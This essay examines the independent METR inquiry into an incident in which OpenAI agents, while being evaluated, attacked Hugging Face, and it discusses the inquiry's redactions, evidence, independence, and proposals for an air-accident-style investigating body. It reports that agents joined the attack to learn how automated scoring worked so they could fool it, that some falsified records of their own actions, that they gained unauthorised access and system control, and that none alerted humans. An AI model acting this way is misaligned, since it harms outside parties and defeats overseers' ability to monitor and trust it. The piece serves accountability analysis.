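OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the private version had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on drafts four times, and in response the researchers made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

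On the first page, the researchers state that, except where the report notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This assurance is useful because readers can't judge the importance of information they haven't seen. But it covers only conclusions about the seven questions. One redaction the report notes concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which would interest anyone who wants to know why the incident happened.

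### How the evidence improved

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. On their second visit, the researchers took 15 messages about the attack and looked for their authors in these transcripts, but found only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

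OpenAI then invited the researchers back again and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time they sampled 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact point where an agent had written them. The check is good evidence that few transcripts were missing. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not reveal activity missing from both.

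The researchers learned only on their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would probably not have heard about this from the researchers.

### An investigation done mostly by AI

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. If they averaged 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all. The researchers had six days on site, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis.

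These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR lists all this among the inquiry's limitations and adds that the researchers could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

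GPT-5.6 Sol probably shared some blind spots with the agents it was examining. Another company's model would have been a better choice, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

### What the outside report added

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's has 37 pages and METR's has 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

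| | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Main period covered | May to July | 7 to 13 July |
| Agents involved | No total in the main text | About 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Messages and files exchanged | No total in the main text | More than 70,000 |
| Why the agents attacked | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could fool it |
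| Tampering with records | Attempts, none of which affected the logs that graders or monitors see | Small falsifications in at least 96 transcripts |
| Warnings that staff missed | Described | Outside the scope |

The outside report made the incident look larger and the agents' motives look worse. It also disclosed that no agent had alerted a human and that only three to six had considered doing so.

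The two accounts of tampering are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may have meant only that no agent managed to change entries already in the log, and the researchers didn't see that happen either. But they did find false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their report doesn't resolve the difference.

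OpenAI disclosed more about its own mistakes than the outside report did, because the researchers had agreed not to examine them. OpenAI said its staff had investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. After a second alert on 5 July, it made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A company has little reason to invent admissions like these, so they are probably true. Its more flattering claims need closer checking. For example, OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the outside researchers were not allowed to assess that claim.

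### Whether such an inquiry can be independent

Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, wanted the logs themselves, and told OpenAI in a letter that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". He also listed questions OpenAI had not answered, including how often its models gained unauthorised internet access, whether the required safeguards were in place, and what happened to the data the agents took.

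Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened his own investigation in September. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* quotes his complaint that the outside investigators "had limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed. He also accused OpenAI of redacting "many important details" from its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). METR's statement about redactions applies only to METR's report, so it doesn't address that accusation.

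The researchers supplied some of the best evidence for the critics in a footnote, where they explain that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR depends on AI companies for access, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on factories for fees, and refusing payment doesn't remove that dependence. Readers can allow for the conflict of interest because METR disclosed it, but they can't tell how much it changed the report.

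The main reply to the critics is that the alternative was probably no outside account. The researchers published four weeks after agreeing the terms, and much of what they found was unwelcome to OpenAI. Casar used their figures in the same letter that criticised their access. OpenAI also gave them more time and data than it first agreed to. METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent".

This is a good defence of the researchers' decision to take part, but a weaker defence of the arrangement. Under this precedent, the next company would be free to refuse an inquiry, offer only the first two days or choose friendlier investigators.

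### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

According to Goyal and colleagues, California's SB 53 did not apply because its definition of a reportable incident centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. No deaths or injuries were reported at Hugging Face, and the agents were being evaluated when they attacked it.

Exempting evaluations from reporting is sensible when a test stays inside the company, because developers who had to report every bad result might run fewer tests for dangerous behaviour. The exemption makes much less sense once the agents have broken into somebody else's systems. A duty to report tests that harm outsiders would have covered this case without discouraging ordinary tests.

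OpenAI and METR told the public about the incident, but European law may also have required a report to a regulator. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that the incident falls under the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents.

### The comparison with air accidents

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Their *Guardian* article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes, uses as a model the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents. The right-hand column below follows their description of its powers.

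| | Inquiry at OpenAI | US air accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Getting evidence | The researchers asked, and OpenAI decided | Investigators can issue subpoenas |
| Keeping records | OpenAI held the records and supplied copies | The aircraft's operator must preserve wreckage and records |
| Talking to staff | The researchers asked to speak with OpenAI's researchers | Investigators can confer with employees |
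| Publishing | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Investigators have legal authority to tell the public what happened |

The power to compel evidence would matter most for questions about people's decisions. OpenAI shared a great deal about its agents' reasoning, but an investigator would also want to know who let the test continue on 27 June and why, and few companies would voluntarily hand over emails about that.

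It also matters who holds the evidence. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit those messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did. An investigator with custody of the main model could also have tested in a sealed environment whether it would do worse things, which was one of the topics missing from the agreed scope. OpenAI had good safety reasons to lock the model away, but doing so kept the researchers from examining the most important piece of evidence.

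Arnold and Llerena argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. Other officials have some legal power. The Next Web reports that by September, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence, 42 attorneys general had opened a broader investigation, and Hawley had given the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. The METR and Redwood researchers had the technical knowledge but could not compel OpenAI to cooperate. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and research leaders asked the administration for an independent investigation supported by outside auditors, which would combine legal power with technical knowledge.

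The comparison with aviation has limits. Air accident investigations usually take a year or more, and by then an AI company would have replaced the models involved, so a new agency would need to publish early findings, as METR did. AI incidents are also easier to hide than plane crashes, because the company may be the only one able to see its agents misbehave. Hugging Face noticed this attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's systems, outsiders might never have heard about their misbehaviour, so the agency would also need companies to have a broader duty to report incidents than California imposes.

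Companies would worry about trade secrets and endless inquiries. Arnold and Llerena suggest legal protection for some confidential information, clear conditions for opening an investigation, and a scope limited to the incident.

### The effect on public trust

Nobody appears to have measured whether the inquiry changed public trust in OpenAI. Pew's June survey came before the incident. YouGov's October findings on British attitudes to AI companies came after it, but they can't separate the inquiry's effect from the effects of the attack or other AI news.

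People who learned that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that staff had let testing continue after an alert, had good reason to trust OpenAI's testing less. They might also have given the company some credit for letting outsiders investigate. A survey that asked only whether people trust OpenAI would mix these two reactions. A better survey would ask separately about the company's competence and honesty, and would compare people who had read only OpenAI's account with people who had also read METR's.
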